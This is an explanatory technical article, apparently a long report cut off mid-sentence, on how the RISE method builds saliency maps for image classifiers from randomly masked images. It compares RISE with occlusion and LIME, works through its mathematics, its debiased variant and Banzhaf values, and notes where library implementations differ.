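# How RISE builds saliency maps from randomly masked images, and the limits of explaining a model by masking its input

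## What is a saliency map, and why make one by hiding parts of the image?

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of numbers that records how much each pixel mattered to a model's score for one class of object. Researchers usually display it as a heat map over the picture, with red where the numbers are high. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a way to make such maps without access to the model's inner workings. Their method, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), runs the model on thousands of copies of one image, each with a different random selection of regions dimmed towards black. It then averages the masks, giving the most weight to those that left the model's score high. RISE is a perturbation-based attribution method, which means it estimates the importance of parts of an input by changing or hiding them and recording how the output changes.

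### What there is to explain

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one number for each class on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters over the image in many successive layers. Many were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The last layer gives each class a raw score, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the raw scores for sheep, cow and dog are 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

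Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so each class's probability depends on the scores of the other classes. If the raw score for sheep falls from 2 to 0 and the other two scores stay the same, the probability of cow rises from 0.24 to 0.58, though the evidence for a cow has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores for this reason when they generated pictures typical of a class. RISE normally uses the probability.

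Petsiuk and colleagues open with a photograph of several sheep, which ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, classifies as "cow" as well as "sheep". The class probabilities don't explain why. A saliency map for "cow" has its high values on the one black sheep, while the white sheep account for the "sheep" classification. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network's training photographs contained few black sheep. The map locates the pixels behind the "cow" score, but the explanation about training data is a guess, as they acknowledge, and testing it would require examining the training set.

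The other example is a photograph of two birds, for which the network gives "bird" 100% and "person" 39%. The map for "person" highlights the bird on the left. The two scores add up to more than 100%, so this network cannot be using a softmax across its classes. It scores each class separately, which suits photographs with several kinds of object. A saliency map is specific to one model, one image and one class, so the same photograph can yield quite different maps for different classes.

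### With and without access to the model

Many ways of making saliency maps are white-box methods, meaning that they use the model's weights, gradients or internal activations. Simonyan and colleagues used the derivative, or gradient, of the raw score for a class with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. The size of the derivative is the pixel's value in the map. In a colour image, each pixel has one derivative for each of the three colour channels, and they kept the largest in size. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, computes them all in a single backward pass through the network.

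Grad-CAM, a very common white-box method, produces a coarser map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each is a small grid of activations that are high where a particular learned pattern appears in the image. They compute the gradient of the class's raw score with respect to every entry in a feature map and average those gradients into one weight for the map. Then they multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative totals to zero. In the network VGG16, this gives a 14 by 14 grid, which they enlarge to the size of the image. The method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

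A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It takes far more computation than methods that use the model's internals, because every altered copy of the image needs its own forward pass. *AnswerMap* (2026) puts RISE at 4,000 to 8,000 passes for one map, so someone who has the model's weights needs a reason to choose a black-box method.

Masking is often the only option because the model's internals are unavailable. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that companies' paid interfaces to their models give no access to gradients or attention weights. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, make the same point about commercial software that reads tissue slides. RISE still needs a numerical score for the class, so a product that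 returns only a label leaves out most of the information RISE averages. Other models, such as random forests, have no gradients because their output is a vote among many decision trees and changes in jumps.

Black-box methods are also useful when the model's weights are available. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control when comparing explanations across different kinds of network, because RISE treats them all the same way. Hiding a region also tests how the score changes without it, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the pixels. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient maps as useful for quick inspection and debugging, but argues that testing what the model relies on requires perturbation. It cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found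 that some visually appealing saliency maps failed to reflect the model's parameters.

### The sliding square

The simplest such experiment predates RISE by five years. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or merely using the scene around it. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability the classifier gave the correct class, and repeated this with the square at positions across the whole image. Plotting the probability at each position gives a map, with low values where the hidden patch mattered.

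In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's most probable class became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the lettering caused the strongest response in the network's top convolutional layer, but covering the wheel hurt the classification most. The part of an image that causes the strongest response inside a network may not be the part that most affects its output, which is a reason to measure the output.

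Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a version of this method that moves a window of 64 by 64 pixels in steps of 8. On their images of 224 by 224 pixels, a window that stays within the frame has 21 positions across and 21 down, so one map takes 441 runs of the model. They say little about the method's flaws beyond noting that the window's size is fixed. They explain why a fixed size matters in a passage on image captions, where they discuss a related method that probes the model with small patches. They argue that a method tied to one patch size depends more on the size of the object and captures less of the surrounding context. The same argument applies to the sliding window, since a 64-pixel square can cover all of a distant bird but only a small part of a cow in close-up.

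### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many parts of an image at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, for text as well as images. For an image, it works as follows.

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out a random set of superpixels, run the model on the altered image and record the score. Do this many times.
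3. Give each altered image a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Lightly altered images count for more.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels were visible. Each superpixel's coefficient is its importance.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of superpixels in the linear model. They choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Fifty superpixels can be hidden in about 10¹⁵ different patterns, so LIME, like RISE after it, samples only a tiny fraction of them.

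Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a photograph for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, and LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard, which seems an understandable reason for it. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 people who saw its predictions, two of which were wrong, 10 trusted it at first, and only 3 did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This was an easy case, with a single large flaw that the experimenters had planted, but people hope to make this sort of discovery with saliency maps.

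Petsiuk and colleagues argue that LIME's superpixels, which follow colour and texture, may fail to capture the regions the model actually uses, and they illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfish. They also warn that LIME's linear approximation, though fairly good close to the original image, may not represent a sufficiently complex model faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that the linear fit can fail even close to the original if the model is highly non-linear there. They also named another limitation: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why. RISE would do no better in that case, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. RISE does not use a linear fit, and it replaces superpixels with a coarse random grid that does not depend on the picture's contents. Only experiments can show whether such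 a grid captures the right regions any better.

### Three choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 removal-based methods, including occlusion, LIME and RISE, can each be described as a combination of three choices.

One question is how to remove a feature. A classifier takes a full image as input, so something has to replace any pixels that are removed. This report calls the replacement the fill value. It may be zero, a default such as grey, a blurred version of the original, or new content from a generative model. Zero does not always mean black, because images may be adjusted before the network processes them. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture, so zero stood for the average colour.

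Methods also differ in which quantity they track. All three methods here track the model's prediction for a single image, in practice its score for one class. Others track the model's error, on one image or over a whole dataset.

The remaining choice is how to boil the results down to one number per feature, and here the three part ways.

| Method | Hidden pixels become | Output watched | Number for each region |
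|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | Class score | Score of the full image minus the score with the region hidden |
| LIME (images) | A default, such as grey | Class score | The region's coefficient in the linear model |
| RISE | Zero | Class score | Mean score over the masked images in which the region is visible |

Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish and some water. The score for "goldfish" is 0.9 if at least one fish is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Occlusion, which hides one thing at a time, never changes the score, so it gives each fish an importance of zero, the same as the water. Suppose we instead hide each of the three regions at random, with even odds. A linear model fitted to all the combinations equally (leaving out LIME's weighting and its limit on the number of regions) gives each fish a coefficient of 0.4 and the water 0. RISE's average is 0.9 for each fish and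 0.7 for the water. Both methods therefore rank the fish above the water, which occlusion does not, but RISE's values are meaningful only relative to one another, since even the irrelevant water gets 0.7.

Covert and colleagues stress that the three choices are independent. RISE's averaging doesn't require a fill value of zero, so a user who distrusts black patches can blur the hidden regions instead without changing the rest of the method. RISE is the only method in their survey that summarises each feature by the mean score when that feature is visible.

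### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Researchers grade saliency maps with numerical tests, three of which recur in work on RISE. Two come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who built on earlier ideas. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) graded heat maps by altering the most salient regions first and measuring how fast the model's score fell. Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) described a "deletion game", where the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, and a "preservation game", where the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score up.

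Deletion starts from the full image. The tester removes pixels in batches by setting them to a constant value, starting with those ranked highest in the map. The model is run after each batch, and the probability of the class is plotted against the share of pixels removed. The area under this curve is the deletion score. A lower score is better because it means the probability fell earlier.

The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again in the map's order of importance. The score is the area under the resulting probability curve. A higher score is better because it means that restoring a few pixels was enough to bring the probability back.

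The pointing game compares the map with objects that people have already marked in a photograph. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) devised it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The tester makes a map for a class present in the photograph and finds the map's highest point. If the point falls on a marked object of that class, it is a hit; otherwise it is a miss. Accuracy is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object so that methods with very coarse maps could compete more fairly.

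## How does RISE make its random masks?

RISE's masks depend on the size of the image but not on its contents or on the model, so a program can make them all in advance. Each mask begins as a tiny grid of zeros and ones, which the program enlarges and then crops to the size of the image. For an image of H by W pixels and a grid of h by w cells, Petsiuk and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Draw the grid. Each cell is 1 (visible) with probability p, the keep-probability, and otherwise 0 (hidden). The cells are independent of one another.
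2. Enlarge the grid to (h + 1)C_H by (w + 1)C_W pixels, where C_H is H/h and C_W is W/w, both rounded down. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels by blending neighbouring cells.
3. Cut out a window of H by W pixels. Its top edge lies a random distance from the top of the enlarged grid, between 0 and C_H pixels, and its left edge a random distance from the left, between 0 and C_W. This window is the mask.

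The program then multiplies the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel alone, 0.5 halves its intensity and 0 removes it. In pseudocode, with f for the model's score:

```
C_H = ceil(H / h)
C_W = ceil(W / w)

for i = 1 to N:
    grid = h by w array, each entry 1 with probability p, else 0
    big  = bilinear_resize(grid, (h + 1) * C_H, (w + 1) * C_W)
    y    = random integer from 0 to C_H - 1
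    x    = random integer from 0 to C_W - 1
    M[i] = big[y : y + H, x : x + W]

    masked   = image * M[i]      # same mask for red, green and blue
    score[i] = f(masked)
```

The pseudocode rounds C up, as does the mask code in DIANNA, an open-source library of explanation methods. Rounding makes no difference when the cells divide the image evenly. Otherwise, rounding down can leave too little room for the window to move. With 10 cells across 224 pixels, rounding down gives C = 22 and an enlarged grid of 242 pixels, but a 224-pixel window that starts 22 pixels in needs 246. Rounding up gives C = 23 and a grid of 253 pixels, which is enough.

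### A 7 by 7 grid on a 224-pixel image

Petsiuk and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid, images of 224 by 224 pixels and a keep-probability of 0.5 in all their experiments. They give no reason for choosing 7 or 0.5. With these settings C is 32, so the enlarged grid measures 256 by 256 pixels and the window can shift by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. On average 24.5 of the 49 cells are visible, and about 95% of grids have between 18 and 31.

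To see what interpolation does, take a window that starts 7 pixels down and 20 pixels across. The image pixel in row 110, column 80 (counting from zero) then lies in row 117, column 100 of the enlarged grid. Horizontally, that is 25% of the way from the centre of the third column of cells to the centre of the fourth. Vertically, it is 71% of the way from the centre of the third row to the centre of the fourth. The pixel's mask value is a weighted average of the four cells around it, and each weight is the product of a vertical and a horizontal closeness. Suppose two of those cells, diagonally opposite, are visible:

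| Cell | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 3 | 1 | 0.287 × 0.752 = 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Row 3, column 4 | 0 | 0.287 × 0.248 = 0.071 | 0 |
| Row 4, column 3 | 0 | 0.713 × 0.752 = 0.536 | 0 |
| Row 4, column 4 | 1 | 0.713 × 0.248 = 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 0.393 |

The pixel keeps about 39% of its intensity.

Petsiuk and colleagues call C, which is 32 pixels here, the size of a cell, but their enlarged grid stretches seven cells over 256 pixels, making each about 36.6 pixels wide. The 224-pixel window is therefore only about 6.1 cells across. Cells of 32 pixels would require an 8 by 8 grid. Because the window moves by less than the width of a cell, the image contains strips about 5 pixels wide where no border between cells can ever fall.

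### Why the masks are blocky, soft and shifted

A simpler method would be to hide each pixel independently. Petsiuk and colleagues had two objections to this. One is that it may cause "adversarial effects", where a slight change in pixel values causes a large change in the model's score. The term comes from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Randomly hidden pixels aren't designed to fool a classifier, but they could still change the score for reasons unrelated to which object is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues raise this as a possibility and don't report testing it.

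Petsiuk and colleagues also object to hiding pixels independently because a larger space of possible masks needs more samples for a good estimate. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 pixels, so hiding them independently allows 2^50176 masks, a number with 15,105 digits. A 7 by 7 grid allows 2^49, or about 563 trillion.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Even with the coarse grid, 8,000 masks cover only about one in 70 billion possible grids. The error of an average over random samples depends on the number of samples and how much they vary, and hardly at all on how many others were possible, which is why a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

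A better reason to prefer blocks is that masking pixels independently barely changes how much of an object is visible. Suppose an object covers 5,000 pixels. With a keep-probability of 0.5, about 95% of the masks would show between 48.6% and 51.4% of it. Nearly every masked copy would contain the same half-visible, speckled object, so the scores would be little help in locating it. If the object instead fills a block of four grid cells, all four are hidden in one grid out of 16 and all four are visible in another one out of 16, so the model's score can differ between masks that hide the object and masks that show it.

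The masks have soft edges to avoid adding shapes of their own to the picture. In discussing evaluation, Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of image on a plain background for a balloon. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, gives the same reason for blurring RISE's masks and adds that the blur smooths the final map.

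Because RISE interpolates between grid cells, its masks dim most pixels rather than hiding them completely. Away from the edges of the grid, a pixel is fully visible only if all four cells around it are visible, and fully hidden only if all four are hidden. At a keep-probability of 0.5, each case has a 1 in 16 chance, so about seven-eighths of the pixels in a typical mask are partly dimmed. The change from visible to hidden is always spread over one cell's width, so larger cells have blurrier edges.

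Sakowicz separated the two settings in a variant called VRISE. It replaces the square cells with irregular polygons and softens them with a Gaussian blur, whose strength the user can set. The polygons come from a Voronoi mesh, made by scattering points at random and assigning each pixel to its nearest point. These masks are slower to produce because building the mesh, drawing the polygons and blurring them each take about as long as RISE's single enlargement step.

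Petsiuk and colleagues say only that the random shifts "allow more flexible masking". Sakowicz shows that without them, the grid imprints itself on the saliency map, and its lines remain traceable even when the masks are blurry. If the grid never moved, a bird's head that lay across the border between two cells would be split in the same place every time, and the two halves would be visible or hidden independently. Shifting the window sometimes puts most of the head inside one cell. With 32 possible positions in each direction, each grid can produce 1,024 different masks. Instead of shifting its masks, VRISE draws them from several different meshes, so that the borders fall in different places.

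### The average mask value is p at every pixel

Interpolation and shifting change individual masks a great deal, but they leave the expected mask value the same across the whole image. Write B₁, B₂ and so on for the cells of the small grid, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights at a given pixel. The mask value there is

M = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …

Each cell has an expected value of p, since it is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected value of M is therefore

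E[M] = w₁p + w₂p + … = p(w₁ + w₂ + …) = p

because the weights sum to one, as they do in the table above. The argument works for every position of the window, so it also works when the position is random. RISE uses this number when it turns the scores into a map.

The result holds for expected values. In a real set of 8,000 masks with a keep-probability of 0.5, the average at a pixel typically misses 0.5 by about 0.004. The result also depends on how the program handles the borders. If it treated everything beyond the grid as zero, the weights of the real cells near the edge would sum to less than one, and the outermost part of the enlarged grid would be darker on average.

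Because each cell is independent, a grid can also come out entirely hidden or entirely visible. Sakowicz calls such grids uninformative. A fully hidden grid adds nothing to the map, and a fully visible one adds the same amount everywhere, so either way the program has spent a run of the model without learning where anything is. For a grid of s by s cells, the chance is

p^(s²) + (1 − p)^(s²)

At the standard settings, a 7 by 7 grid with a keep-probability of 0.5, the chance that the cells are all hidden or all visible is about one in 280 trillion. For a 3 by 3 grid with a keep-probability of 0.1, it is nearly 39%. Sakowicz's most thorough remedy is to shuffle the list of cells and make the same number visible in every grid, rounding up if needed. Rounding can raise the average slightly. At the standard settings, 25 of the 49 cells are visible, which is 0.51 instead of 0.5.

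### How other implementations differ

Petsiuk and colleagues released a Keras notebook and a version of RISE optimised for PyTorch. Other libraries have their own versions, and their default settings may produce quite different masks. *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, from Facebook's TorchRay library, uses the settings that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet50, while the Xplique library uses their settings for VGG16. MindSpore, a framework from Huawei, uses a finer grid by default. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* cites the official Keras notebook as its basis, but both it and the Muppet library use far fewer masks than the original experiments.

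| Implementation | Number of masks | Grid | Keep-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues, experiments | 4,000 (VGG16) or 8,000 (ResNet50) | 7 by 7 | 0.5 |
| Facebook (TorchRay) | 8,000 | 7 by 7 | 0.5 |
| Xplique | 4,000 | 7 by 7 | 0.5 |
| MindSpore | 6,000 | 10 by 10 | 0.5 |
| DIANNA | 1,000 | 8 by 8 | Chosen for each image |
| Muppet | 800 | 7 by 7 | 0.1 |

DIANNA chooses the keep-probability by testing nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, with 100 masks for each, and using the one at which the scores vary most. That takes 900 runs of the model before the 1,000 that produce the map. Muppet's setting leaves about 5 of the 49 cells visible on average, so each mask has about a 0.6% chance of hiding the whole grid, or roughly 5 masks in a set of 800.

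In TorchRay and MindSpore, p is the chance of keeping a cell, although a comment in TorchRay's code describes it as the chance of hiding one, and a comment in MindSpore's describes it as the share of the input to be masked. The mistake has no effect at the default of 0.5, but a user who sets p to 0.1 in TorchRay, expecting to hide a tenth of the picture, will hide nine-tenths of it.

The libraries also treat the borders differently. TorchRay adds a ring of mirrored cells around the grid before enlarging it, so the outermost pixels blend the edge cell with its inner neighbour. Its cells are exactly 37 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. DIANNA also mirrors the grid, through a setting in its resizing function. Mirroring keeps the weights summing to one, so the expected mask value remains p up to the edge. MindSpore and Datumaro, a data-handling library from Intel, add no padding and let a general-purpose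 resizing function handle the borders.

MindSpore differs most from the original in how far it shifts the masks. It enlarges the 10 by 10 grid to only 10 pixels more than the image, regardless of image size. On a 224-pixel image, each cell is 23.4 pixels wide but the crop window can move by at most 10 pixels, so more than half of the image's width can never contain a cell border. Under the original procedure, the window would move by up to about 22 pixels. The developers appear to have used the number of cells where they needed the width of a cell in pixels.

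Another difference is when the program multiplies the image by the mask. DIANNA multiplies before running any preprocessing function the user supplies, so a hidden pixel in an ordinary photograph is black. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) gives a formula for RISE that multiplies after preprocessing, when zero can represent the average colour, as it did for Zeiler and Fergus.

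Some programs reuse their masks across images. TorchRay resets its random seed to 0 at every call, so images of the same size get the same masks unless the user changes the seed or supplies other masks. XAITK's *RISEGrid*, which borrows its code from Petsiuk and colleagues, draws its random grids when the user creates the mask generator, and the user can then apply that generator to many images. MindSpore, DIANNA and Datumaro draw new masks for each image.

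Reusing the same masks makes results repeatable and lets a researcher compare two models on identical masked images. But if the masks happen to show one corner slightly more often than another, the imbalance will affect every map in the same place, and averaging over many images won't remove it. Reusing masks can also make results look more stable than they are. Running TorchRay twice on the same image with the default seed should give the same map, however noisy that map is, so a test of the noise requires a different seed for each run.

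## How do the scores of masked images become an importance map?

After the model has scored the masked images, RISE combines the scores and the masks into a map. The program multiplies each mask by its score, adds up the results, and divides the total by the number of masks times the keep-probability. With the names from the earlier pseudocode:

```
S = H by W array of zeros

for i = 1 to N:
    S = S + score[i] * M[i]

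S = S / (N * p)
```

If a mask has a value of 0.393 at some pixel and the masked image scores 0.8, the mask adds 0.8 × 0.393, or about 0.31, to that pixel's total. A classifier scores all its classes at once, so the same masked images can yield a map for every class. Facebook's TorchRay computes all of these maps.

### The mean score when a pixel is visible

Petsiuk and colleagues derive this calculation from a definition of importance. They define a pixel's importance as the score the model gives on average when that pixel is visible and the rest of the mask is random:

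S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

Here λ is a pixel, I is the image, M is a random mask, and M(λ) is the mask's value at that pixel. I ⊙ M is the masked image, and the vertical bar means "given that". The reasoning is that masked images tend to score high when the important pixels are visible.

The derivation assumes masks made only of zeros and ones.

1. Write the expected value as a sum over every possible mask m. Each score counts in proportion to the chance of drawing that mask, given that λ is visible: S(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ m) · P[M = m | M(λ) = 1].
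2. Replace the conditional probability with a fraction. Its numerator is the chance of drawing m and having λ visible, and its denominator is the chance that λ is visible.
3. Simplify the numerator. If m hides λ, the numerator is zero. If m shows λ, it is just P[M = m]. Since m(λ) is 0 or 1 accordingly, m(λ) · P[M = m] covers both cases.
4. Simplify the denominator. The chance that λ is visible equals the expected value of M(λ), which is p.

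The result is a weighted sum of masks:

S(λ) = (1/p) Σ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P[M = m]

Nobody can compute this sum in full, because there are far too many possible masks. RISE estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing masks at random and averaging over those:

S(λ) ≈ (1/(pN)) Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

This is the calculation in the pseudocode. It omits the probability P[M = m] because more likely masks already appear more often in the sample. The estimate has some sampling error, and it no longer matches the definition exactly because interpolation gives most pixels a mask value between 0 and 1.

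### A constant plus a covariance

The definition looks only at masks that show the pixel, so it never asks how the model scores when the pixel is hidden. To see what follows from that, rewrite the formula using the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

Cov(f, M(λ)) = E[f · M(λ)] − E[f] · E[M(λ)]

RISE computes E[f · M(λ)] / p, and E[M(λ)] is p, so

S(λ) = E[f] + Cov(f, M(λ)) / p

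E[f] is the mean score over all the masked images. It is the same for every pixel, so all the map's information about location comes from the covariance between the score and each pixel's mask value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes RISE as estimating "the marginal expectation of f", but that is only the constant E[f], which would give every pixel in the map the same colour.

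An irrelevant pixel has a covariance of zero, so its value in the map is the mean score, which is why the water in the goldfish example got 0.7. A pixel whose presence lowers the score gets less than the mean, but its value is still positive because probabilities are never negative. Heat maps are easy to misread because the coldest areas may be evidence against the class, while irrelevant areas lie somewhere between the coldest and the hottest, at a level readers can't identify from the colours.

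### An image with four cells

Suppose an image consists of four cells, A, B, C and D, and the masks have hard edges. With a keep-probability of 0.5, the 16 possible masks are equally likely. The model gives a score of either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which cells are visible. We can then work out the exact map for three simple models:

| The score is 0.9 when | A | B | C and D | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
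| A is visible | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B are both visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A or B is visible, or both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For the model that needs both A and B, four of the eight masks that show A also show B. Those four score 0.9 and the other four score 0.1. The eight scores add up to 4.0, and dividing by pN, which is 0.5 × 16 = 8, gives A an importance of 0.5. Eight masks also show C, but only two of those show both A and B. Their scores add up to 2 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.4, so C gets 0.3.

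C and D are irrelevant to all three models, yet their values range from 0.3 to 0.7. A value of 0.5 marks an irrelevant cell in the top row but an essential one in the row below. We therefore cannot compare values from different RISE maps unless we also know the mean scores.

When only A matters, its importance is 0.4 higher than that of the irrelevant cells. When the model needs both A and B, or when either is enough, A and B are each only 0.2 higher. Yet covering only A would lower the score to 0.1 if the model needs both cells, and leave it at 0.9 if either is enough.

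The maps for these two models differ by 0.4 at every cell because their mean scores differ. That difference disappears if the program rescales each map before displaying it, as Datumaro does by setting the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. Both maps then show A and B at 1 and the rest at 0.

A model might also start from a score of 0.1 and add 0.4 for each of the two cells that is visible. Its map has 0.7 for A and B and 0.5 for the other cells, which is again a contrast of 0.2. In a real photograph, the mean score doesn't show which way the model works either, because many other things affect it.

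### Debiased RISE

Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, encountered this shifting constant when they applied RISE to traffic signs. The values in one map ranged from 0.016 to 0.023, and in another from 0.375 to 0.550. An importance threshold of 0.1 would select nothing in the first image and everything in the second. The dataset has 43 kinds of sign, so a model that assigned them equal probabilities would give each 0.023. Masking the first image had apparently reduced the model's probability for the correct sign to about chance, though the model classified the unmasked image correctly.

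Their remedy is to subtract the mean score when the pixel is hidden:

D(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1] − E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 0]

The estimate from a sample of masks is

D(λ) ≈ (1/N) Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · (Mᵢ(λ) − p) / (p(1 − p))

With a keep-probability of 0.5, each score counts +2 where the pixel is fully visible, −2 where it is fully hidden, and 0 where it is exactly half dimmed. The program needs no further runs of the model. In the four-cell example, the results are:

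| The score is 0.9 when | A | B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is visible | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| A and B are both visible | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0 |
| A or B is visible, or both | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0 |

After the subtraction, the irrelevant cells are at zero in every case, and a negative value would mean that showing a cell lowers the score. But the subtraction also removes the only difference between the maps for the last two models, so they are identical even before any rescaling.

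Hatakeyama and colleagues prove that a pixel gets an importance of exactly zero if hiding it never changes the score, whatever the rest of the mask. The proof pairs each mask that shows the pixel with an otherwise identical mask that hides it. The two masks have equal scores, and the first is as likely among masks that show the pixel as the second is among masks that hide it. The average score is therefore the same with the pixel shown or hidden, so the difference between the two averages is zero.

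This argument requires each pixel to be visible or hidden independently of the others. RISE masks set each cell independently, but neighbouring pixels tend to be visible or hidden together. A patch of sky next to a bird's head is usually visible when the head is, so it gets a positive value even if the sky has no effect on the model's score. Sampling error also keeps the values of irrelevant pixels from being exactly zero.

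Debiasing doesn't change which pixels rank highest. Multiplying out the estimate gives

D(λ) = (S(λ) − mean score) / (1 − p)

so debiased RISE subtracts one number from the whole map and divides by another. This holds exactly for any sample of masks, soft ones included. Anyone who has kept the mean score can convert an existing map without running the model again. It also means that debiasing can't improve the results on deletion, insertion or the pointing game, which depend only on the order of the pixels. Its benefit is to give zero and the sign a meaning.

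Hatakeyama and colleagues tested the sign on ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50 and 8,000 masks. In a picture classified as "suit", the area around the suit was positive and the necktie was negative. This is probably because ImageNet has separate classes for ties, and the softmax raises their probability at the expense of "suit". The negative value would then mean that the tie is evidence for another class, not that it makes the picture look less like a suit.

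Hatakeyama and colleagues also developed MC-RISE (Multi-Color RISE), which paints the hidden cells red, green, blue, white or black and makes a separate map for each colour. The subtraction is reversed here, so a positive value means that painting over a pixel in that colour raises the score. One model had mistaken a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". Painting the centre of the sign red strongly raised the score for "priority road", which led them to suspect that overexposure had washed out the colour. Ordinary RISE can't show the effect of different colours, because it only dims pixels towards a single fill value.

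In the XAITK library, *RISEStack*, which runs the whole procedure, debiases the map by default. *RISEScoring*, which only combines existing masks and scores, does so only if the user supplies the keep-probability.

### The link to game theory

With hard-edged masks and a keep-probability of 0.5, debiased RISE computes a quantity that game theorists have studied since the 1960s. A cooperative game assigns a value to every group of players, such as the profit a group of employees would make by working together. Here the players are the grid cells, and a group's value is the model's score when only those cells are visible.

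The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a measure of power in voting, is a player's average contribution over all the groups that the player could join:

ψ(A) = (1/2ᵈ⁻¹) Σ [score with A added to the group − score of the group without A]

where d is the number of players and the sum runs over every group that lacks A. There are 2ᵈ⁻¹ such groups. If every mask is equally likely, the average of these differences is the mean score with A visible minus the mean score with A hidden, which is the definition of debiased RISE. Covert and colleagues note that ordinary RISE is closely related to the Banzhaf value but disregards the groups without the player.

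A 1992 result by Hammer and Holzman also connects this to LIME. If we drop LIME's weighting and penalty and fit a linear model to all the masks, its coefficients are the Banzhaf values. The 0.4 for each goldfish in the earlier example is therefore a Banzhaf value, and debiased RISE also gives 0.4.

Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value, a different average of the same contributions. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with everything hidden, so each one is a share of that total. Banzhaf values need not add up to it. Suppose the score is 0.9 when A, B and C are all visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Adding A changes the score only if B and C are already there, which is true of a quarter of the groups, so A's Banzhaf value is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The values for the three cells add up to 0.6, while the total change is 0.8. If ten cells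 had to be visible instead of three, each would get 0.8/512, or less than 0.002, even though hiding any one of them from the full image would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.1.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use a generalisation that works for any keep-probability. It replaces the equal weights with the chance of drawing each mask, and a keep-probability above 0.5 favours lightly masked images. They also estimate an interaction for each pair of features, meaning the extra effect of showing both beyond the sum of their separate effects. This can distinguish the models that the single-cell values cannot:

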